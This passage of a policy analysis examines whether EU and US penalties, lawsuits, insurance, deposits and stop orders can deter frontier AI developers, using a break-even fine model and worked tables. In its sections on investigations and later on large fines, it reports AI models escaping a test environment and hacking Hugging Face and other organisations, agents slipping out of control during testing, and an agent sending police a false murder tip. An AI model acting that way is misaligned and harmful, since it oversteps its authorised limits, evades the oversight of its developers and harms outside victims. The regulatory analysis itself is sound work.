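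The table compares these maximums with revenue in 2025, the latest full year. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies that year, so their figures are approximate and come from press reports. Google's figure is for its parent company, Alphabet.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $13 billion | $4.5 billion | $403 billion |
| AI Act, maximum fine (3%) | $390 million | $135 million | $12.1 billion |
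| SB 53, maximum per violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Time to earn that sum | 40 minutes | 2 hours | 80 seconds |
| RAISE Act, maximum for a repeat violation, from 2027 | $3 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Time to earn that sum | 2 hours | 6 hours | 4 minutes |

The AI Act's maximum equals about eleven days' revenue for each company. To reach the same total under SB 53, California would have to prove about 390 violations by OpenAI or 12,100 by Google. The $25 billion judgment against Meta in the privacy case that New Mexico brought in 2021 depended on counting each misleading statement once for every person who might have seen it. Counting violations this way would be harder under SB 53, which mostly penalises a developer for failing to publish a document, report an incident or follow its own framework. A developer that leaves out one risk assessment has probably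 committed one violation, however many people use the model.

### A cap based on last year's revenue

If the Commission fined a company in December 2026, the fine could not exceed 3% of the company's 2025 revenue. That limit would be close to 3% of 2026 revenue for a mature company like Google, but only 1% for a company whose revenue tripled from 2025 to 2026.

Anthropic has grown even faster. It said in April 2026 that its revenue was running at more than $30 billion a year, over six times its total for 2025. At that rate, it would take in $135 million, the maximum fine, in less than two days. A cap set at 3% of the current annual rate would be at least $900 million.

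The lag matters less if the case is slow. The base year is normally the year before the authority's decision, so a fine in 2028 for something a company did in 2026 would be capped at 3% of its 2027 revenue. A growing company that expects a long investigation should expect a higher maximum than the table shows. But the value of getting ahead of a competitor may also grow while the Commission investigates, and the company keeps that value during the investigation.

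The cap is weakest for a developer that has not yet sold much. A startup that spent billions of dollars training a model and released it for free in Europe would face a maximum fine of €15 million.

### Can the Commission impose daily penalties?

Article 101 is unclear about periodic penalty payments, which would grow each day until a developer complied. Its first paragraph lists four grounds on which the Commission may impose "fines", then sets out what the Commission must consider when fixing "the amount of the fine or periodic penalty payment". The article does not specify when the Commission could impose a periodic penalty payment, how large it could be or when it would stop.

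The AI Act probably does not let the Commission impose periodic penalty payments on model developers. The Digital Markets Act has a separate article that grants this power, lists its purposes and caps the payments at 5% of average daily turnover. The AI Act has no such article for model developers. Article 101's heading and its rules on review by the Court of Justice refer only to fines. The court held in *Könecke* (1984) that even a non-criminal penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis. The AI Act mentions periodic penalty payments in passing, with no rate or trigger, which probably does not meet that standard. The mention may be left over from the wording of other EU laws.

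The Commission can achieve some of the effect of daily penalties by fining a developer repeatedly. It could fine a developer for breaking the rules, request a corrective measure, and fine it again for ignoring the request. The length of the violation also affects the size of the fine. But before each fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and let it respond. The developer saves little by complying a day sooner, whereas each further day of refusal added to Microsoft's daily penalties.

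A daily penalty at the Digital Markets Act's maximum rate would take 219 days to exceed the AI Act's maximum fine. It would therefore add most in a long dispute, and Microsoft, Apple and Meta have often responded to orders from European regulators with long disputes.

### Restricting access to the market

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties or to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found. It can also ask the developer to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one.

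Withdrawing a model from the EU could cost a developer far more than the fine. Suppose a developer earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, nearly all of it from one model. If its revenue is steady, the revenue lost by withdrawing the model would equal the maximum fine after about 55 days. Its profit would fall by less, because it would no longer pay to run the model for European customers, but it could also lose those customers to a competitor permanently.

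A year without the European market would cost the developer 20% of its revenue, while the fine for ignoring the request is at most 3%, so paying one fine and staying in the market might be more profitable than obeying. But repeated fines would narrow the gap, and national authorities might act against products built on the model. Open refusal also seems unlikely for a company that sells to European banks and governments, since they would hesitate to rely on a model that the Commission had ordered off the market.

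A market restriction is less useful against a model that the developer uses only internally, because there are no sales to stop.

### Investigations in Europe and Washington

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models left a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed soon afterwards that its Claude model had attacked three organisations during tests.

The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could begin that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The procedural rules for such a case had been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings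 Implementing Act* page.

The Commission would first have to show that the AI Act applies. The act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and lawyers doubted in October that the act covered these incidents, a question also raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument seems stronger if the company already sells a closely related model in Europe, because the failure may also concern that model.

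A developer could also argue that the Commission cannot fine it for the Hugging Face incident in July. Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers did not start until 2 August 2026. The Commission would have a better case if it could show that the same weaknesses continued into August. For models on the market before August 2025, the enforcement powers start a year later, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

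If the Commission imposes a fine, an appeal will not automatically postpone payment, unlike in Ireland. The Court of Justice can also increase a fine under Article 101, so an appeal carries some risk for the developer.

On 14 October, the US FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). Each demand was more than 50 pages long. The agency was looking for possible violations of consumer protection law and also planned to make senior executives testify.

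The FTC generally cannot seek a fine for a first violation of this kind, as with Facebook in 2012. The investigation may still deter somewhat, since a settlement could restrict the business and other authorities or private plaintiffs could use the documents.

### The Midas Project's allegation

The first public test of SB 53 came in September 2026, when the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year. Forlini (2026) describes the dispute in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

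In May OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires. The company promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It would assign the model a tier from one to three for each risk, and the tier would determine which safeguards applied. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them.

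OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had published assessments under an older internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, and said the newer document explained how its existing practices met legal requirements. The older policy covers cyberattacks, and OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating for that risk. But the Midas Project objected that the policy includes no assessment of loss of control, the risk that the July incident had just brought to attention.

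If OpenAI promised in its framework to assign tiers and did not, the allegation looks strong. OpenAI might answer that it assigned them internally, or that its other assessments served the same purpose. Even if a court found OpenAI liable for all three alleged violations and imposed the maximum for each, OpenAI would owe $3 million, or two hours' revenue at its 2025 rate. Delaying a major release by a day to complete the assessments could easily cost more.

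The law also gives developers a reason to promise less. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that companies choose their own rules and must then follow them. A company that promises only to consider the risks is much harder to penalise than one that commits to detailed tests and can break that promise in many ways. Ford's critics created a similar incentive when they used its risk calculations against it in court. Larger penalties for companies that break their own frameworks would strengthen this incentive unless the law also set minimum standards for the frameworks' contents.

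### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its main company in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about its precautions. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents.

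Bonta relies on two older and broader laws. The state's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and its public nuisance law covers conduct that interferes with the community's rights or safety. Vinyas's (2026) summary of the complaint, posted on the forum LessWrong in *Vinyas's Shortform*, lists no claim under SB 53.

The July incident apparently did not break SB 53's reporting rules, which generally require a report on a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, writes that the incident fell outside the law's rules on disclosure and enforcement, and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before it passed, but in August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing. That change would make a sanction more likely,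 but the maximum penalty would still be $1 million per violation unless lawmakers raised it too.

Bonta might still have had a claim under SB 53. A developer's framework must cover catastrophic risks from its internal use of a model, including the risk that the model evades oversight, and the complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. But Bonta would have to show that the policies OpenAI allegedly broke were part of its framework, which the Unfair Competition Law does not require.

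According to Vinyas, the suit asks for:

- an injunction against the unfair practices, and an order to end the public nuisance
- civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant
- restitution, which means returning money or property gained through the unfair practices
- disgorgement of the profits from them
- legal costs

The $2,500 maximum per violation is far below SB 53's, but a court may find many more violations. If it counted only 80 losses of control, each defendant would owe at most $200,000. If it counted one violation for each Californian whom OpenAI misled about safety, and there were a million, each defendant would owe at most $2.5 billion. In 1973 California's Supreme Court counted a violation for each customer that an encyclopaedia seller had deceived. It would be harder to prove who saw or relied on OpenAI's statements about how it tests models.

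The demand for OpenAI's profits could be worth more or less than the penalties. It is the only part of the claim tied directly to what OpenAI gained, as a gain-based fine would be. But OpenAI was still losing money in 2025, and unsafe testing does not itself produce sales. A court could try to estimate what OpenAI saved on monitoring, which is probably a small sum, or what it earned by releasing models sooner, which would be very hard to prove.

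The court orders may matter most to OpenAI, since they could change how it develops models. Vinyas found the requested injunction somewhat vague. Some of the other states suing OpenAI want it to stop developing new models until outsiders have verified its safeguards. Four nonprofits also seek an injunction in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which they filed on 12 November against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. The complaint does not ask for civil penalties, which only public prosecutors can collect under that law.

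Most of the other states' suits concern harm to ChatGPT users, while California's concerns harm to the owners of the hacked systems and the wider public. Like the victims of BP's oil spill, these victims are mostly not the company's customers, so OpenAI may lose little money over the attacks unless the courts make it pay.

OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, its spokesperson told Boone (2026) that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misbehaving agents. OpenAI is right that other developers have had similar incidents, but that does not rebut the charge that it misled people about its precautions. Suing one developer can deter the others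 if they think they could be next, as fines on a few paper mills did. But such suits are slow. New Mexico filed its privacy case against Facebook in 2021 and did not get the $25 billion judgment until October 2026, while OpenAI released three versions of its models between June and September 2026.

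## How large a penalty would have to be to deter a frontier AI developer

OpenAI would owe at most $3 million if a court upheld all three alleged violations of California's AI safety law. Ford saved money by leaving out a part, and Facebook may have earned extra revenue by misleading its users. A frontier developer that skips a safeguard may gain something much larger, a better chance of building the most capable model before its competitors do.

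### The break-even fine in a race

Let V be the difference between what a developer is worth if it leads the industry and what it is worth if it doesn't. Skipping a safeguard, such as a few weeks of testing, raises its chance of leading by q and saves it a cost c. The gain is then q × V + c. If the chance of a sanction is p, the developer breaks even at a fine of

F = (q × V + c) / p

Suppose V is $1 trillion, q is 1%, c is zero and p is 30%. The developer gains $10 billion on average by skipping the safeguard, so only a fine above $33 billion would deter it. If its annual revenue is $65 billion, the 3% cap in the EU's AI Act limits the fine to just under $2 billion.

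All of these inputs are assumptions, and V is especially hard to estimate. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). But a share price averages over every outcome investors consider possible. If they give Anthropic a one-in-three chance of leading, the price is consistent with a company worth $3.75 trillion with the lead and $750 billion without it, which makes V $3 trillion. The price is equally consistent with a company worth $1.8 trillion with the lead and $1.725 trillion without it, which makes V only $75 billion. The second case is more realistic if customers are willing to use several developers' models.

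A rough value for q comes from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), which models three equal AI companies racing to build a system that surpasses human scientists. Its numbers imply that finishing a month earlier raises a company's chance of winning from 33% to about 35%, so q is 1% for a safeguard that takes about 18 days. Gan chose the size of this effect so that each company in the model would put half of its computing power into research, and did not estimate it from real races.

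The 30% used for p is close to the share of frauds at large listed companies that authorities are thought to detect. Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI developers.

The table changes the inputs and compares each result with the $1.95 billion cap.

| Change to the example | Break-even fine | Multiple of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| None | $33.3 billion | 17 |
| V is $100 billion | $3.3 billion | 1.7 |
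| q is 0.1% | $3.3 billion | 1.7 |
| V is $100 billion and q is 0.1% | $333 million | 0.2 |
| p is 10% | $100 billion | 51 |
| p is 100% | $10 billion | 5 |
| c is $1 billion | $36.7 billion | 19 |

If only one of V and q is ten times smaller, the cap is still too low, but the Commission could then deter the developer by raising the chance of a sanction above 51%. If both are ten times smaller, the cap is more than enough. The claim that current fines cannot deter a frontier developer therefore depends on the product of V and q. At a 30% chance of sanction, the cap is too low once the expected gain exceeds about $585 million. With V at $1 trillion and Gan's value for a month's lead, avoiding a single day's delay is worth almost that much. With V at $100 billion, the cap would deter a developer from skipping any safeguard that takes less than about 11 days.

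### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the developer pays at once. Olson (2026), in *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI*, points out that a product can transform the world long before a court decides whether its safeguards were adequate. New Mexico needed about five years to get its judgment against Meta, while Gan's race lasts 18 months, with half the progress in the last three. At a discount rate of 10%, a fine paid five years late would have to be $54 billion instead of $33 billion. If losing the race would bankrupt the developer, it would pay the fine only if it won. If its chance of winning were one in three, the fine would have to be about $100 billion, even without the delay.

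A penalty achieves less when some competitors are outside the regulator's reach. In Gan's model, when one company slows down, its rivals slow down by less, so the risk falls much less than under a rule that binds everyone. Such a rule would lengthen the race from 18 months to 69, but it would need enforcement because each company could still gain by cheating while the others obeyed. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speeding up as before.

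Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the danger of a catastrophe will not restrain developers, even though one would ruin them too. In Tan's model of two competitors, a developer that holds back still suffers the catastrophe if its rival's AI system causes one. Because the loss is the same whether the developer goes first or second, its size doesn't affect the choice. A private penalty restores some restraint because only the developer that goes first pays it. The argument assumes that the rival will go ahead with an equally dangerous system. If the rival would wait or take more care, holding back does make the developer safer.

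Some founders also want to win for reasons other than money. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash to cover a major accident. That is an intuition, and investors and staff who own shares would care about such sums. But Tan describes a motive that fines may not affect, the belief that one's own model will be safer than a rival's. This belief can make the founders who worry most about AI the hardest to deter. Suppose a founder regards a catastrophe as a $20 trillion loss, and puts the risk at 5% if the founder's company wins and 10% if the rival does. Winning is then worth another $1 trillion to the founder, and the break-even fine doubles to $67 billion.

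### Revenue, training cost or company value

Raising the turnover cap to the Digital Markets Act's 10% would allow a fine of only $6.5 billion in the example. A $33 billion fine would require a cap of 51%. For Google, a 10% cap would allow a fine of about $40 billion, which would be enough. Turnover caps are therefore weakest for companies whose value depends on what they may earn later. Investors expected Anthropic to be worth $2 trillion, 43 times its last disclosed annual sales, according to *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026). At that ratio, a fine of 3% of turnover would be 0.07% of the company's value.

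A cap equal to the cost of training the developer's largest model would at least allow a large fine against a startup that has spent billions and sold nothing. But *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) shows that training is hard to define, because developers use one model to generate data for the next, restart failed runs, and add more training after the main run. The paper criticises laws that apply only above a certain amount of training compute, but a company would also dispute what counts as training if its fine depended on it. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate companies according to their total annual spending on AI research or computing. That would also be a more stable basis for a fine, although neither annual spending nor training cost measures how much a developer gains from being ahead of its competitors.

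A share of company value comes closer, because that value includes the profits investors expect from leading. The table applies each basis to a developer with revenue of $65 billion, a market value of $1.75 trillion and a training cost of $5 billion.

| Basis for the maximum fine | Maximum | Share of the $33.3 billion needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of revenue | $1.95 billion | 6% |
| Cost of the largest training run | $5 billion | 15% |
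| 10% of revenue | $6.5 billion | 20% |
| 3% of company value | $52.5 billion | 158% |

The company could pay by issuing new shares to the government, which would spread the cost across its owners without using its cash. But market values are unstable. Anthropic opened at $2.01 trillion on its first day of trading and closed at $1.75 trillion, so a fine of 3% of its market value would have fallen by almost $8 billion that day. Private companies have no daily share price, and Alphabet's market value includes businesses unrelated to the violation.

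Disgorgement works poorly in a race, even when the gain from a violation is large. The developer gained an extra 1% chance of leading, which may not have produced any profit to hand over by the time the case is decided. If the developer does go on to lead, it would probably have led anyway, so a court would struggle to say how much of its profit came from the violation.

### Strict liability and near misses

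Some lawyers would rely on lawsuits by victims instead of fines. Victims normally have to prove negligence, meaning that the developer failed to take reasonable care, but under strict liability the developer pays for the harm however careful it was. Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that American courts already apply strict liability to dynamite blasting and keeping tigers. Porcaro (2026) would extend it to advanced AI in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, and cites OpenAI's hacking incidents as an example. Juries would then no longer have to decide what reasonable care means in a field that changes every few months. The main legal obstacle is that courts have traditionally reserved strict liability for activities that risk physical harm, whereas hackers mostly steal data or money.

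Strict liability was gaining support by October 2026, but Kahn warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (2026) that it might not work and could curtail open-source AI. A developer that gives its model away can't control what users do with it or charge them for the risk. Marcus supports liability in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026) but objects to using it as an argument against regulation.

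Strict liability also does little to deter a developer from risking a catastrophe too large for it to pay for. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, by the law professor Weil (2024), proposes punitive damages for near misses to address this. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. Ordinary damages come to $10 million. If the jury finds that deploying such a system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected harm was $2 billion. Weil would add that amount in punitive damages, or $20 million for each victim.

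This would make developers pay for dangerous systems while they still can. But juries would have to estimate the probability of something that did not happen. Weil replies that regulators have to make similar estimates, and that a jury has the advantage of knowing how the system failed. Weil also accepts that American law generally allows punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and that judges dislike awards many times larger than the compensation. The award in the example is 200 times the compensation, far above the Supreme Court's usual limit of nine times. Legislators could change the malice or recklessness requirement, but they could not overrule the Court on the constitutional limit.

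The sum is also too small if some dangerous deployments never lead to a lawsuit. If only one in ten leads to a near miss that reaches a court, a developer that creates a $2 billion risk expects to pay only $200 million, so the award would have to be $20 billion. Weil concedes that the approach works badly if near misses are rare. In a forum discussion, *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil also acknowledges that developers might learn to prevent near misses without doing much to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Weil would therefore give the most weight to failures where prevention would also reduce that risk.

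Even a correct harm-based award may not deter a developer from skipping a safeguard in a race. The expected harm in Weil's example is $2 billion, while the developer in the race example gains $10 billion by skipping a safeguard. Under Becker's theory, the developer should go ahead because it gains more than others lose. But most of that $10 billion would otherwise have gone to a competitor, so society gains far less than the developer does. A penalty for skipping safeguards in a race should therefore take account of the developer's gain, even when courts can estimate the harm.

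### Compulsory insurance and deposits

Weil would also require developers to carry more liability insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could not deploy a model unless an insurer agreed to cover it or its investors provided enough capital. The developer would start paying for the risk at deployment, years before any judgment.

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, describes how mandatory insurance might work. It would apply only to the few frontier developers, who would need at least about $2 billion of cover for catastrophic risks alone. They could not get this cover from their own insurance subsidiaries, since Google or Microsoft could otherwise insure itself and escape outside scrutiny. Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for roughly 6% to 10% of that amount a year, but Trout expects the market to fail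 for cover much above $500 million. The developers would then have to form a mutual, an insurer they own jointly, or the government could force insurers to share the risk. American nuclear power companies use both arrangements.

At a premium of 10% of the amount insured, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, only 2% of a $10 billion gain from moving faster. Insurance could deter mainly through the insurer's power to inspect the developer and refuse cover. A mutual might hesitate to use that power against one of its owners, although Trout finds that mutuals have generally been better than other insurers at preventing losses.

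Trout estimates that one company can get at most about $20 billion of commercial insurance. In 2025 a liability of that size could have bankrupted Anthropic, but the company raised about $81 billion in its November 2026 share offering. The largest developers can now pay for a very serious accident, though not for a $1 trillion catastrophe.

Tan proposes a deposit instead. Before deploying a model, the developer would place money with an independent custodian and lose it if it deployed without a safety certificate, even if no harm followed. In theory, the deposit should be twice the loss a catastrophe would cause each of two competitors, because the developer has to account for both companies' losses. Nobody could pay that much for a global catastrophe, but Tan argues a smaller deposit would still help.

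A deposit solves several problems with fines. The developer has already handed over the money, so bankruptcy or a long appeal can't prevent its collection. A public release is also easy to detect. If p is close to 100%, a deposit of just over $10 billion would deter as well as a $33 billion fine. But a deposit required at release would not have covered the models that hacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing them. To cover internal models, the rule would have to apply before training or testing, when violations are much harder to detect.

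Governments could also reduce the prize. Tan suggests that the winner share its profits with the loser. If the loser received a quarter of the prize, the gap between winning and losing would halve, and so would the break-even fine. Developers would have to agree to this before they knew who was ahead.

### Personal liability and stop orders

In 2026 several US senators from both parties pushed to hold the makers and users of advanced AI civilly and criminally liable, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers strict criminal liability in UK law for developers whose agents endanger society, by analogy with chemical leaks.

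Fines on individuals would have to be enormous to deter them in a race. A founder who owns 2% of the company receives $200 million of the $10 billion gain, so if the chance of sanction is 30%, the break-even fine is $667 million. The largest fine described above for a British bank manager was £1.1 million. Prison or a ban from the industry would be more effective, particularly against a founder who cares more about running the winning company than about money. But prosecutors would have to prove who decided to skip the safeguard, and a strict rule could punish a manager who had acted reasonably.

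An order that stops a release or a training run takes away the lead itself. Suppose a developer saves 18 days by skipping a test, and the regulator has a 30% chance of finding out. If the regulator can then halt the developer's work for more than 60 days, the developer expects to lose more time than it saves. The regulator does not need to know V, because both the gain and the penalty are measured in days. The threat also works on a founder who wants to win for its own sake.

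The Federal Reserve's limit on Wells Fargo's growth suggests that such restrictions can cost a company more than its fines. Kahn reports that AI companies understood the White House's voluntary requests to carry an implied threat of restrictions on new releases. A ban on sales in one market is weaker than a halt to development, because the developer can continue its research and sell elsewhere. A halt to training would directly reduce the developer's lead, but only the country where the developer works could easily enforce it, and inspectors would need access to the developer's data centres.

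A serious drawback of stop orders is that a mistaken one cannot be fully reversed. By the same calculation, a 60-day halt costs a developer about $33 billion, so it is as severe as the fine it replaces. If a court overturns a fine, the regulator can refund it with interest, as the European Commission had to do for Intel, but it cannot give back the time lost to a halt. Judges can avoid that injustice by suspending the order during an appeal, as they did for TikTok, but the race between developers may then be over before they rule.

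### The case against very large fines

If regulators made mistakes, a $33 billion fine would discourage careful developers from releasing some safe and useful models. A developer that saw a 5% chance of being wrongly found in violation would face an expected cost of about $1.7 billion for releasing a model, and would hold back any model it expected to earn less than that.

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) analyses this trade-off in a general model of cheating and audits. If the harm from false accusations rises with the square of the penalty, the best penalty doesn't depend on how much cheaters gain. When the gain rises, the authority should audit more often and keep the penalty the same. This supports spending more on inspectors before raising fines, but more auditing helps only until detection is certain. In the race example, a fine below $10 billion wouldn't deter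 the developer even if detection were certain.

Other critics want less liability. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that developers who join a system of private oversight be protected from tort claims over users' misuse of their models. They would still be liable for harm from their own use of a model and for breaking statutes. The protection would encourage developers to accept oversight, but it would also remove part of the penalty for releasing a model that criminals can easily misuse.

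Very large fines also give developers a reason to hide incidents. Kahn describes how one of Anthropic's agents tried to fill in visa applications and sent the police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic apparently found out months later, when it searched its own logs. A company that expects a huge penalty may keep fewer logs or search them less carefully. If doing so lowered the chance of a sanction from 30% to 10%, the expected penalty from a $33 billion fine would be $3.3 billion, less than the $4.5 billion expected from a $15 billion fine at 30%.

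*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that acknowledging catastrophic risks and committing to safety standards strengthens negligence claims against developers, but concludes that transparency still reduces liability for responsible ones. Lawmakers could weaken the incentive to conceal risks by punishing concealment more heavily than the incident itself and by protecting employees who report it, though they would still have to find out about the concealment.

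If only American developers face severe penalties, a Chinese developer may catch up, and the world's leading model may come from a company with weaker safeguards. Weil accepts that liability alone cannot solve this and suggests a treaty under which the United States and China would enforce each other's judgments, but doubts that it is feasible. However, a developer that complies does not pay the fine, so its disadvantage is mainly the time and money the safeguard takes. Raising the fine for skipping an 18-day test, for example, does not make the test longer. The objection about foreign competition is stronger when safeguards are slow or when rules are so vague that compliant developers also fear a fine.

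A country with a small market also risks losing developers if its fines are large. A developer that expects to earn $3 billion from a country will withdraw if it expects compliance and mistaken fines to cost more than that. Large fines are therefore more credible from the United States, where most frontier developers work, or from several governments acting together.

Finally, courts may cut the fine. Olson notes that legal experts expect a reduction in Meta's $25 billion penalty. If developers expect judges to halve fines, the authority would have to impose $67 billion to get the effect of a $33 billion fine, and the larger sum is more likely to look excessive. A statute that ties the amount to the gain would be easier to defend than a jury's estimate, but a fine for skipping a test may still look grossly disproportionate if nobody was harmed.

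### Where modest fines are enough

Most of these objections matter little when a duty is cheap to comply with. Suppose that writing and publishing a safety report costs $500,000 and delays nothing. Anyone can see whether the report exists, so p might be 90%. The break-even fine would then be about $560,000, and the $1 million maximum in California's law would be enough.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar argument about India's data protection law. In its example, protecting data costs a company 100 million rupees a year. A company that doesn't do so risks a fine of 2.5 billion rupees and another 1 billion in losses from damage to its reputation. With a 15% chance of a breach that leads to a sanction, the expected loss is 525 million rupees, about five times the cost of complying. Complying is cheaper as long as that chance is above about 3%, so a regulator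 with enough staff matters more than a larger fine.

A duty to report costs a developer little if it has nothing awkward to report. But if an honest test would reveal a danger that takes three days to fix, the delay would cost the developer about $1.7 billion in the race example. A $1 million fine may ensure that the developer publishes a report on time, but it gives it almost no reason to look hard for the danger or describe it accurately.
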